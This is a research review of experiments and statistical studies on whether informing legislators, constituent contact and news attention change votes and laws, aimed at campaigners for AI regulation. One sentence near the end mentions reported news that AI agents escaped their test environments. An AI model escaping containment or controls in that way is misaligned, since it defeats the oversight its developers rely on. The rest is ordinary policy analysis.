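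The experiment shows that a single piece of information can change a legislator's vote, but not that the information changed the law. The state's House of Representatives passed the measure, a one-time tax rebate, by 51 votes to 16, according to Vote Smart (2008). At least 18 supporters would have had to switch sides to defeat it.

Experiments in small legislatures are also imprecise. If those 67 House members were split evenly into an informed and an uninformed group, the margin of error on the difference in their support would be about 20 percentage points. Researchers could detect only a large effect, and when that is the case, they tend to overestimate the effects they find.

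Legislators also talk to one another, so some who received no survey results may have heard about them from a colleague. In *Information Spillovers*, Coppock (2014) reanalysed the votes and concluded that the full effect was about twice the original estimate, but the analysis contained a coding error, and Coppock withdrew the conclusion for lack of evidence in a 2016 correction. Information may well spread through a legislature, which would help a campaign that can brief only a few members, but this experiment doesn't establish that it does.

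A much larger attempt to correct politicians' beliefs failed. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 state legislators to a website that showed public opinion in their own districts. Only 11% looked in the first of two studies, and 2.3% in the second. Those who looked were no better afterwards at estimating what their constituents thought.

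*Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla 2018) describes the first study in more detail. The website covered eight prominent issues, including abortion, the minimum wage and background checks for gun buyers. For each legislator, it gave opinion figures on four of these issues, either for the legislator's own district or, as a placebo, only for a large region of the country. The researchers sent three rounds of emails and followed up by phone, and about 14% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans visited the website. Legislators later misjudged local opinion by an average of 18 percentage points after seeing district figures, 16 after seeing regional figures, and 18 on issues where they had seen none.

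Those averages come from only about 57 people, if 11% of the legislators visited and 22% of the visitors answered the later survey. The results are consistent with the district figures having had no effect, but also with their having reduced errors by as much as a third. The low interest is a firmer finding because it is based on all 2,346 invitations. Most of these legislators did not click a link to find out what their own voters thought, even though the polling was free and came from a nonpartisan source.

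### Calls from constituents

Legislators may take more notice when voters contact them directly. In Michigan, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly assigned state legislators to receive phone calls from constituents urging support for a bill. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, reports that the calls made legislators 11 to 12% more likely to support it, regardless of party, gender or how competitive their district was. The working paper's abstract, as quoted by Washington Monthly, gives the effect as about 12 percentage points, which is a larger effect. If half the legislators would have supported the bill anyway, a 12-point rise would bring support to 62%, compared with 56% for a 12% rise.

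Legislators who got calls received 22, 33 or 65 of them. The experiment was too small to show whether more calls had more effect, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, which argues for contacting politicians. The same article describes an earlier experiment by Bergan in New Hampshire, in which an average of three emails per legislator raised votes for a bill by 20 points. That estimate is 8 points higher than the one for calls, but three emails probably don't work better than 22 calls. The two experiments involved different bills in different legislatures, and estimates this imprecise can easily differ by that much.

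A constituent's call may give a legislator hardly any information about the bill, but it shows that someone in the district cares enough to call. That is closer to salience than to awareness, so the Michigan result is better evidence for organising voters who are already concerned than for explaining AI to politicians.

### Who delivers the information

In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) ran four experiments with three professional lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. In all four, the lobbyist's information did not make legislators more likely to support the measure in public.

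The first experiment most resembles what ControlAI does. A disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues in a southern state arranged to brief 24 members of the lower house in person, and met 22 of them. Each briefing covered four bills, drawn at random from 16. Members assigned to the veteran cosponsored 13.5% of those bills, compared with 16.3% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between the bills, Camp and colleagues estimated the effect at −1.2 percentage points, with a 95% range from −5.3 to +2.9. The briefings may have helped slightly, but a large benefit is unlikely.

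A staff member of the legislature's veterans' caucus gave the same information to other legislators, who cosponsored 26.7% of the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than outside advocates. The experiment gives only weak support to this plausible conclusion, because two bills that were already popular happened to come up unusually often in the staff member's briefings. After the researchers adjusted for this, the effect shrank to 4 points (standard error 3.1), which could be due to chance.

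An experiment in the same legislature a year earlier provides better evidence. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes working for a caucus and briefing about 75 legislators on four bills each, again drawn at random from 16. This information from inside the legislature raised cosponsorship by about 5 percentage points, when legislators on average cosponsored just under 10% of such bills.

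The other three experiments took place in a northern state, where lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators about education funding and asked them to tweet their support. In two of these, 1.4% and 2.4% of legislators who also received a research summary tweeted, compared with 2.9% and 3.4% of those who received only the request. In the last, where the control group received nothing, nobody in either group tweeted. These are weak tests of persuasion because so few legislators in any group did what the lobbyists asked. Lobbying the same people two years in a row didn't seem to help, but that comparison is between one tweet and two.

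Camp and colleagues also point out that all four experiments began after the measures were drafted. Lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when they can suggest what a bill should contain or persuade a committee chair to take it up. ControlAI works partly at that stage, since it offers parliamentarians a bill to introduce. Its briefings in calm periods might therefore achieve more than the veteran's did, though these experiments can't confirm that because they tested only later lobbying.

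### A government that acted on what it learned

The clearest evidence that information can change policy comes from Brazil. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with a national association of municipalities whose convention drew mayors from across the country. They randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that towns collect more tax when they send taxpayers reminder letters. About 38% of the invited mayors came.

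Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether their towns were sending such letters. In the control group, 32% were. Attending the session raised the chance by 10 percentage points, or about a third. Only 37.9% of invited mayors attended. Assuming that an invitation had no effect on those who stayed away, each invitation raised the chance by about 3.8 points, which is 38 more towns with the policy for every thousand mayors invited. This compares well with the AI emails, which may have gained a similar number of clicks.

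Hjort and colleagues also found that mayors who attended still thought more highly of the letters long afterwards, as did their tax officials. In a separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, most changed their estimates of how well an early-childhood programme would work after seeing a study's results, but about a quarter did not. Officials gave more weight to large studies than to small ones. On average, they were willing to give up the equivalent of about $36 from an experimental budget to learn the results.

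Some mayors may have adopted the letters simply because they had just learned about them, regardless of what the research showed. That would be just as encouraging for the view that awareness matters, because the obstacle would still have been a lack of awareness.

But reminder letters are an unusually easy policy. They cost little, bring in money, and need no new technology, and a mayor can adopt them without persuading a majority of a legislature. Hjort and colleagues leave open whether information would have the same effect on an expensive policy. A law that restrained AI companies would be much harder to adopt, since somebody would have to draft, pass and enforce it against firms that stood to lose money.

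Even where information changes individual legislators' votes, its effect on legislation is uncertain. For example, a bill that is 20 votes short will still fail if a campaign wins it 12 more. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, note that many studies examine how lobbying affects legislators' behaviour, but few connect lobbying to what eventually happens to bills.

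### Why some experiments worked

| Experiment | Outcome | What politicians had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler and Nickerson | Votes | A one-time tax rebate | Votes moved toward local opinion |
| Michigan calls (Bergan) | Votes | One particular bill | About 12 points more support |
| Hjort and colleagues | Enacted policy | Whether to send reminder letters | 10 points more adoption among those who attended |
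| Camp and colleagues, lobbyists only | Public endorsement | Veterans' and education measures | No effect detected |
| Kalla and Porter | Beliefs about voters | Nothing immediate | No effect detected |
| Schiff and Schiff | Engagement | Whether to click or attend | 28% and 34% more engagement |

In New Mexico and Michigan, legislators had a vote coming up. Information about a decision due next week is more useful than general information, and legislators don't have to remember it through months of other news. Kalla and Porter offered polling on eight national issues when no particular decision was coming up, which may be why so few legislators looked at it.

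The measures were also ready and, at least in New Mexico and Brazil, easy to carry out. A convinced legislator only had to vote, and a mayor only had to have letters printed. This fits Kingdon's view that attention is most useful when a workable proposal already exists.

Undecided politicians should be easier to persuade as well. Few legislators build a career on their position on a one-time rebate, so a survey of their district could decide that position. But most have already taken a side on abortion, and their party would notice if they switched. Kalla suggests that legislators may care more about the views of their national party or their most influential constituents than about those of the average voter in their district.

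AI meets the last of these conditions better than the other two. The poll of Ohio's legislature suggests that many politicians are probably still undecided. But a ban on superintelligence is neither cheap nor close to a vote in most legislatures. A bill that only required companies to report dangerous incidents would be a more promising subject for a briefing, though it would do much less to prevent extinction.

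These explanations are guesses made after the results were in. Nobody has tested them by randomly varying a policy's cost or the timing of a vote, and the experiments differ in many other ways. A pending decision seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen to an outsider. In Camp and colleagues' first experiment, the veterans' bills were already drafted and pending, and nine of the 16 became law that session, but the campaigner's briefings had no visible effect.

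### News stories and the public

The best experiment on public attention is reported in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017). Over nearly five years, the researchers recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiments. In each of 35 experiments, two to five outlets agreed to publish stories on the same subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration, climate or jobs. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, then randomly chose which week the stories would run.

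On the first day, the stories raised the number of Twitter posts about the policy area by 19.4%. Over the week, they produced about 13,166 extra posts. King and colleagues emphasise an increase of 62.7%, which they get by comparing the week's extra posts with a single average day. Compared with all the posts that week, the increase was about 10%, which is still impressive for a few small outlets. The increase was similar among Democrats and Republicans.

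By the sixth day, the effect had fallen to about zero. Downs expected public attention to last much longer before fading, but he was writing about national alarm over a problem, which takes far more than one set of stories to create. The result suggests that a burst of coverage will start a conversation, but that a campaign needs more coverage to keep it going.

The stories also shifted the balance of opinion in the posts by 2.3 percentage points toward the view expressed in the articles. Some people may have changed their minds, or people who already agreed may have become more likely to post. Schiff's 2024 study of public and official messages about AI examines whether officials respond to such conversations, but it is not an experiment.

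*Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments conducted with Focus Online, a large German news site, on crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. The researchers randomly showed about 15,200 people either true or false stories, presented as ordinary news or as sponsored content. The stories had a large effect on people's factual knowledge but almost none on their political attitudes or policy preferences, at least in the short term.

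That is bad news for any campaign that expects people to demand action once they understand a problem. But the finding may apply less to superintelligence, because most German readers had probably thought about crime and the economy many times, whereas a person who has never heard the case for extinction risk has no settled opinion to defend.

### A talk about extinction

A talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 offers a more direct look at how people respond to that case. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Harvard physics teacher Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes and took questions from the audience.

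Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience the same questions before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 could be matched across both surveys. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The mean better measures the change, because people chose between ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move in jumps. Most people (54 of the 89) gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one, and six gave a lower one.

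The change depended on what people already knew:

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Gave a higher estimate | Gave a lower estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

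Alfour would predict this pattern if persuasion is easy and most people just haven't heard the argument. Newcomers changed their views the most, and none came to think the risk was lower. But there were only 15 newcomers, plus one person who had heard nothing at all, and two people account for the entire fall among the experts.

The study has no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effects of hearing a persuasive speaker and answering the same question twice. Some people may have raised their estimates because they sensed that the organisers, one of whom had just given the talk, hoped they would. The audience had also chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, so that figure had little room to rise, and it reached only 96%.

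The organisers could easily have made the evidence stronger by randomly assigning half the audience to give an estimate before the talk and the other half afterwards, then comparing the two halves. Nobody would have had an earlier answer to stick to or revise, though social pressure could still have affected answers given after the talk. A follow-up a few months later would have shown whether the new estimates lasted.

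The Social Change Lab's British trial suggests that higher estimates of the risk also don't necessarily lead to action. A talk like Soares's could make an audience more frightened without leading them to do anything about the risk.

### Costly laws and lasting effects

Experiments work best when researchers can compare many similar decisions. They could compare dozens of legislators in New Mexico and hundreds of mayors in Brazil, but the United States has only one Congress. If campaigners briefed every member and Congress then banned superintelligence, researchers could not observe what it would have done without the briefings.

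Running the experiment across American states would partly solve this problem, but there are too few states. Suppose a campaign worked in 25 randomly chosen states but not the other 25, and that 10% of states would pass a strict AI law without it. The experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the campaign raised that share to roughly 42% in the states where it worked. An increase half that large would be a great success for the campaign, but the experiment would probably miss it.

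Measuring individual politicians' support is more practical. ControlAI has no control group for the sign-up rate among the parliamentarians it briefs, but it could create one by randomly choosing which British MPs to brief first. With about 200 MPs in each group, it would have a good chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in the share supporting its statement. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take about 680 in each group, more than the whole House of Commons. Even a clear effect on signatures would not show that briefings change how MPs vote on laws.

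Opponents could also respond to a real campaign, which they rarely do in an experiment. The callers in Michigan all asked for the same vote. If a bill threatened to stop AI companies from training their next systems, the companies could organise their own calls, warn of lost jobs and pay for advertisements in members' districts. The 12-point gain from constituents' calls on an ordinary bill might then shrink or disappear, or the fight might draw more attention to the issue and help the campaigners.

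Most of these experiments ended within days or weeks. The longest, by Hjort and colleagues, followed towns for up to two years, but that was still within one mayoral term, so it doesn't show whether the next mayor kept sending the letters. In a longer experiment on AI, legislators in the control group would keep hearing about AI from the news, colleagues and companies, and after a few years they might know as much as those the campaign had briefed. The difference between the groups would then disappear even if the briefings had worked.

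## Statistical studies of public opinion, attention and law

Researchers can't randomly assign laws to governments, so they compare what the public wanted with what governments did across hundreds of policies. Most of these studies find that policy tends to follow public opinion, and more closely when an issue is salient. This suggests that making AI matter more to voters would help campaigners. Fewer studies look at AI itself, and they mostly measure what politicians talk about or which bills they introduce.

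### When policy follows opinion

The sociologist Paul Burstein (2003) combined the results of earlier studies and found that public opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of cases, with a substantial effect in at least a third. The effect was stronger on more salient issues, and it remained when studies accounted for interest groups, parties and elites. Burstein warned against generalising too far because pollsters mostly ask about issues that people already care about. Less is known about obscure issues, where opinion probably matters less.

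Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) compared 39 policies on subjects including abortion, health care and education across the 50 US states. National polls interview too few people in most states to measure opinion there, so Lax and Phillips estimated how support varied between different kinds of people, then adjusted for how many of each kind lived in each state.

States were much more likely to have a policy if more of their residents supported it, yet policy matched the majority's view only about half the time, no better than chance. This could happen if, for example, states adopted a policy only when support exceeded 65%. More support would make adoption more likely, but every state with support between 50% and 65% would go against its majority. An issue's salience was one of the largest influences on how often policy matched majority opinion.

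*Democratic deficit on salient issues* followed seven prominent health and immigration policies over time and found that the gap between opinion and policy had narrowed somewhat. States were more likely to bring a policy into line with opinion when the majority was large, even after accounting for their existing policy. Large majorities often support AI regulation in polls, but usually in response to general questions. Support for a particular bill may be much closer to 50%.

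Individual legislators' votes match public opinion a little more often than policy does. In some states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a public vote on whether to keep a new law. Matsusaka (2024) used the results of such votes on 32 laws in nine states to measure what each district wanted, and compared this with 4,094 votes by legislators. The legislators had voted with their district's majority 66% of the time. The figure for ordinary laws may be higher, because people mostly force a vote when they think the legislature got something wrong.

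In *The importance of salience*, Bromley-Trujillo and Poe (2018) distinguished between two senses of salience, whether a state's residents see climate change as a problem and how much attention they pay to it. They found that salience helped explain which states adopted climate policies, and examined how it interacted with membership of environmental groups. But states where people worry about the climate also tend to elect Democrats, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in policy comes from salience. The distinction between concern and attention also matters for AI, since many Americans tell pollsters that AI is dangerous but rarely think about it.

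Soroka and Wlezien compared the United States, Britain and Canada and also found that governments respond more to public opinion on salient issues. In their model, the public behaves like a thermostat, wanting less further action once a government does more about an issue. If that applies to AI, a modest first law could satisfy much of the demand for regulation and make a stricter one harder to pass.

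### Whose opinion counts

Studies of public opinion and policy usually treat the public as a single group. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) divided it by income, and their results are the best-known challenge to the idea that ordinary voters shape American policy. They collected 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about proposed policy changes. For each change, they estimated support among people at the 50th and 90th income percentiles, recorded which side the main lobbying groups took, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

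Gilens and Page found that policy changes happened about 18% of the time when 20% of well-off people favoured them, and about 45% of the time when 80% did. Lobbying groups seemed to matter about as much. Changes happened 16% of the time when the groups were strongly opposed and 47% of the time when they were strongly in favour. Once Gilens and Page accounted for both well-off people and lobbying groups, the views of middle-income people made almost no difference.

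Well-off and middle-income people agree about most policies, which makes it hard to separate their influence. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, argues that the method can therefore greatly underestimate the influence of people in the middle. Gilens, in *Simulating representation*, responded by recalculating the uncertainty with 2,000 random resamplings of the data and got almost the same answer. This shows that the estimates are precise, but it can't rule out bias, because every resampling would share any bias in the original data.

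*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, found that the two groups disagreed in only 185 of the 1,779 cases, and that the rich got their way in 53% of those. With a sample that small, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the two groups may have won equally often.

*Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (Enns, 2015) points out that well-off and middle-income people can also disagree without their disagreement affecting policy. Suppose that well-off people support every proposal by 10 points more than middle-income people do. A proposal with 55% support among the well-off then has 45% support among middle-income people, so the majorities disagree. But both groups rank the proposals in the same order, so a government that passes the most popular ones will pass the same ones whichever group it listens to.

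In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, Gilens (2015) replies that ordinary people who get what they want only because richer people want it too have not influenced policy. Andrew Gelman (2026), a statistician, asked Enns whether the original conclusions were so wrong, given that Enns's newer work finds proposals more likely to become law when the affluent like them more than others do. Enns answered that this would be a different mechanism, and objected that the "affluent" in this research are roughly the top fifth of earners, not the truly rich.

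The dispute over income may matter less for AI than for taxes or the minimum wage. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, well-educated people with high incomes preferred safety to innovation, though less strongly than others did. The finding about lobbying groups is more of a problem for campaigners, and the replies mostly do not challenge it. It supports the view that organised interests decide policy, but it is based on proposals made before AI companies were major lobbyists.

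Gilens and Page also found that policy change is difficult even when it is popular. Proposals that 80% of the public supported became policy only about 43% of the time. A campaign for a ban on superintelligence has to overcome this resistance to change, which benefits AI companies.

### Public attention and Congress

Schiff (2024) compared when the public, Congress and the press wrote about AI from January 2017 to December 2019. The data were 4.9 million Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles that mentioned AI.

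Schiff used lists of keywords to sort the messages and articles by subject. "Innovation" covered AI's effect on the economy, "ethics" covered issues such as bias, rights and safety, and "competition" mostly meant the contest with China. A message could fall under more than one subject. Schiff then counted each group's weekly output and tested whether Congress wrote more about a subject in weeks when the public did.

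The table shows how many more messages Congress sent in a week when public messages on the same subject were one standard deviation (a fairly typical fluctuation) higher. The last column gives the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if there were no real link.

| Subject | Extra messages from Congress | Increase | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.3% |
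| Innovation | 0.46 | 20.2% | 1.5% |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13.1% | 14.9% |
| Competition | 0.03 | 3.7% | 73.3% |

The percentages depend on the weekly baseline. Schiff uses 6.66 messages a week, but 1,477 messages over three years is about 9.4 a week. Against that average, the increase for AI in general would be about 16%.

These comparisons are within the same week, so they can't show who moved first. Schiff therefore also used a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each group's activity from the recent past of all the groups. The equation for Congress looks like this:

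Congress this week = constant + a₁ × Congress last week + a₂ × Congress two weeks ago + b₁ × public last week + b₂ × public two weeks ago + c₁ × press last week + c₂ × press two weeks ago + error

There are similar equations for the public and the press. If b₁ and b₂ are both zero, adding the public's recent messages to data on Congress and the press does not improve predictions of what Congress will do next. Otherwise it does, and researchers usually say that the public "leads" Congress. To show the size of the effect, they use the equations to simulate a sudden rise in public messages and its consequences over the next few weeks.

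The public led Congress in paying attention to AI in general and to innovation, but had no detectable lead on ethics or competition. Public activity accounted for about 9 to 10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI. Congress had no comparable influence on the public.

The result for ethics is uncertain. In the same-week comparison, the estimates for innovation and ethics differ by only 0.2 messages a week. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of that difference is roughly 0.26, so the public may have influenced both equally. Congress also sent so few messages that the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

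Public attention does not explain why Congress became interested in AI ethics. Over the three years, the share of Congress's AI messages that mentioned ethics rose from almost nothing to about half, while the public's share rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. Experts and the press are more likely to have prompted Congress's interest. This suggests that Congress can take up a worry about AI before most of the public does, which is somewhat encouraging for groups that brief politicians directly.

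The 4.9 million messages are also a poor guide to what ordinary Americans thought, because many of the people who used #AI probably worked in technology or wanted to sell it. Congress's messages are evidence of attention, but members can write about AI often without voting for any law.

Schiff's result is unusual. An earlier study by Barberá and colleagues (2019) examined 100 policy topics and found that overall the general public did not lead Congress's priorities, though more attentive groups, including supporters of members' own parties, did to a modest extent. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) describes a similar pattern in the states, based on New York University research that analysed more than 122 million Twitter messages from 2018 and 2021. State legislators took up issues that their constituents were discussing, especially constituents who belonged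 to a party and followed state politics closely. They also took up issues raised by members of Congress and, to a lesser extent, local media. Presidents and national news outlets did not have much influence on which issues they discussed.

A campaign that wants state laws on AI may therefore do better by persuading a few thousand committed party members in each state than by getting a story onto national television. But the research covers many issues, and legislators may be less willing to follow their supporters on a technical issue like AI.

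### Which states legislate on AI

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) covers state AI bills from 2018 to August 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. States introduced 181 bills and enacted 27, or about 15%. The share of proposals that became law may have been higher, because legislators often introduce the same bill in both chambers and only one version needs to pass.

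Some AI laws promote AI rather than restrict it. In 2020, for example, Utah passed a law to bring universities and companies together on AI projects. Parinandi and colleagues therefore separated bills that protected consumers, such as a Colorado proposal on government use of facial recognition, from the rest, which were mostly about economic growth. Democrats and liberals were more likely to vote for the consumer protection bills, while votes on the other bills showed no clear pattern. AI votes were less partisan than most at first, but by 2022 they were more partisan than the average vote.

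States were less likely to pass AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that politicians feared looking indifferent to people's jobs. But the inflation figure is national, with only one value a year, and a handful of years can't separate its effect from everything else that changed. Unemployment was highest in 2020, when the pandemic also cut many legislative sessions short. States under full Democratic control seemed more likely to pass AI laws, though the evidence was weak.

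Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) analyze more recent legislation for Brookings in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*. Their 385 bills include at least one from every state. They describe these both as bills from the 2025 sessions and as bills from January 2023 to October 2025, which makes it hard to say how fast legislation is growing. They recorded whether each bill passed but do not report how many did, so their count can't be used to update the 15%.

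Denford and colleagues looked for combinations of conditions that states with many AI bills had in common. The two that stood out were a young population with a Democratic-leaning electorate, and high incomes with a Democratic governor. California, New York and Illinois had both combinations. States with few bills tended either to lean Republican or to have an older population along with lower incomes or a Republican governor. The researchers conclude that some states lack the money and staff to regulate AI, while others don't want to.

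This implies that campaigners need to do different work in different states. A state without the staff to write a bill may need a draft and some expert help, but a state whose leaders dislike regulation needs a different argument or different leaders. Telling voters about the danger addresses neither problem directly. Neither this analysis nor the earlier study of state bills tests awareness, because neither measures what people in each state had heard or thought about AI.

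### Attention as a cause and as a result

Statistical studies of attention and law share the problem that a third factor may cause both. Suppose an AI system causes an accident. The public complains online that week, and members of Congress respond the next week because their staff take longer to prepare a statement. A vector autoregression would show the public leading Congress. But Congress may have been reacting to the accident and would have done the same if the public had said nothing.

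Schiff acknowledges that the models leave out focusing events, but thinks few outside influences would have brought AI to politicians' attention without going through the media or the public. That is doubtful, because companies and officials also brief politicians directly. The government can also cause a burst of attention, as it did when Trump signed an executive order in February 2019 to promote AI.

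Influence can also run from politicians to voters. People who trust a party often adopt its leaders' views, so a researcher who later compares opinion with policy may find that they match and wrongly conclude that the politicians followed the public. Polls taken before the leaders took a position would help to show who influenced whom. The rise in Republican opposition to data centers in 2026 probably did not come from voters adopting Trump's view, since he supported building them.

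A bill can also make an issue salient, because newspapers cover a subject more when a legislature is about to vote on it and the bill's supporters run advertisements. Part of the link between salience and policy may therefore come from laws that were already in progress. This would lead campaigners to overestimate what they could achieve by drawing attention to a subject on which no bill was advancing.

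Experiments avoid these problems by assigning attention at random, but researchers have rarely been able to trace its effects through to a law. A more practical study would measure awareness and salience in every state before each legislative session, then follow every AI bill until it passed or failed. National news, such as the July 2026 news that AI agents had escaped their test environments, reaches all states at about the same time. If the states where awareness grew most then passed more AI laws than states with similar politics and budgets, the news alone could not easily explain the difference.

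## Earlier technologies and campaigns: when attention became lasting law

Most research on attention and policy stops when a law passes. Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) traces what happened to American reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines and other areas after Congress enacted them. The reforms that lasted broke up the old alliance between an industry and its regulators and gave new groups a reason to defend the change.

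*The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013) compares two reforms that began with similar enthusiasm. In 1978 Congress deregulated the airlines and arranged to close the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had protected them from competition. This left airlines that disliked the new system with no friendly agency to turn to. In 1986 Congress closed many tax loopholes but kept the procedures through which lobbyists had won them, and the loopholes came back.

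Benefits that arrive late also weaken a law. The Social Security Act of 1935 taxed wages from 1937 but delayed pensions until 1942, and Congress had to bring the first payments forward to keep the programme popular. A 1988 law that added drug coverage to Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, passed by a wide margin but lasted only about a year. Opponents falsely claimed that every pensioner would pay the top premium of $800, and support collapsed even among those who stood to gain most.

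A law to prevent extinction from AI would be vulnerable in the same way. In a 2021 Niskanen Center interview, *Can Democrats design social programs that survive*, Patashnik called it a warning sign when a policy's benefits are spread thinly while its costs fall quickly and heavily on a few. Restraining AI would cost a handful of companies a lot at once, and nobody could point to the catastrophe it had prevented. Patashnik and Zelizer note that such laws can still last, as the Clean Air Act has, usually because they create a strong institution or pay someone to carry them out. Firms that test and audit AI systems might come to defend an AI law for that reason.

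### How often laws die

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked federal spending programmes and found that each had about a 1% chance of ending in each of its first ten years, after which the risk slowly fell. Patashnik puts the yearly chance that a young programme ends or changes substantially at 4 to 5%. If those rates hold steady, about 10% of programmes end within a decade (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and between 34% and 40% end or change substantially. The risk rises when a Congress inherits a programme from one with a different party balance.

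Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that major laws made by strong, unified coalitions went longer without being amended than those made under divided government or by a House and Senate that disagreed. Other research that Patashnik cites found that Congress is more likely to repeal a law if one party passed it alone. These results can both be right, because a compromise leaves both sides wanting to adjust the law, while a one-party law gives the other party something to repeal when it returns to power.

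The most encouraging evidence for campaigners comes from American states. In *How long do policy changes matter*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff describes a study of more than 800 state policies that voters narrowly approved or rejected in referendums since 1900. Measures that won 51% of the vote probably differed from those that won 49% mostly by luck, so comparing what later happened to them shows the effect of passing. A century later, just under 80% of the narrow winners were in place, compared with just under 40% of the narrow losers, some of which had passed at a later attempt.

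Freitas-Groff thinks policies persist because people stop paying attention to them. If so, the loss of interest that Downs described can kill a bill in committee but also protects a law once it has passed. The study found no evidence that policies build their own support over time, which fits poorly with Patashnik's account. But it measured only whether some version of a policy remained in place, not whether anyone funded or enforced it. Policies also persisted less when they affected more people or had drawn more news coverage. A law restraining AI would probably do both, so its supporters can't rely on public inattention to preserve it.

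Together, these studies suggest that a law is more likely to last if:

1. an organised group soon gains from it, or makes investments that depend on it;
2. it creates an institution to carry it out, and weakens the institutions its opponents relied on;
3. more than one party supports it;
4. its supporters keep enough power during the first decade to repair its flaws;
5. the subject then becomes quiet enough that politicians gain little by reopening it.

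The fifth condition is based mainly on the referendum study. The list leaves out popularity in polls because Patashnik thinks that polls taken when a law passes are a poor guide to whether it will last, and that organised groups matter more.

### Recombinant DNA in the United States

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some feared that a modified bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to pause the riskiest experiments. Scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, issued guidelines that required its grant recipients to take similar precautions.

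That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned that Harvard planned a laboratory for such work and asked researchers to suspend the more hazardous experiments. A board of local residents studied the question for several months, and in February 1977 the city passed an ordinance that allowed the research under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. Several other towns and a few states adopted their own rules.

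Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977, and none became law. Scientists lobbied against them, and new evidence suggested that the laboratory bacteria would struggle to survive outside. Senator Edward Kennedy, who had sponsored the most prominent bill, withdrew his support that autumn. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines the next year but never abandoned them and was still revising them in 2024.

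So the attention produced lasting rules without a federal law. The guidelines met the second condition because they required each research institution to set up a biosafety committee. They were also easy to loosen, so scientists had little reason to demand their abolition. Congress may have lost interest because of the lobbying, which would support the view that organised interests decide policy, or equally because the danger looked smaller. The method would transfer poorly to AI, because the NIH's power came from its grants and the leading AI companies pay for their own research.

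### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

The European Community adopted its first law on releasing genetically modified (GM) organisms in 1990, when few people had heard of them. The public became alarmed in 1996. That March the British government acknowledged a probable link between "mad cow disease" and a fatal human illness, and in the autumn the first American shipments of GM soya reached European ports. GM food had not caused the illness, but officials who had wrongly called beef safe were now vouching for an unfamiliar food.

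Environmental groups campaigned against genetically modified (GM) crops, and supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own products. The EU stopped approving new GM crops in 1998, and in June 1999 several governments said they would block approvals until stricter rules existed. Laws passed in 2001 and 2003 required safety assessment, tracing and labelling. In 2015 the EU let member states ban cultivation of approved GM crops, and more than half did so in all or part of their territory.

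Europeans worried about genetically modified food without knowing much about genetics. In a 2005 Eurobarometer survey, only about four in ten knew that ordinary tomatoes contain genes. Strict law therefore doesn't require an informed public, though it may help if shops and organic farmers come to depend on the rules for their business.

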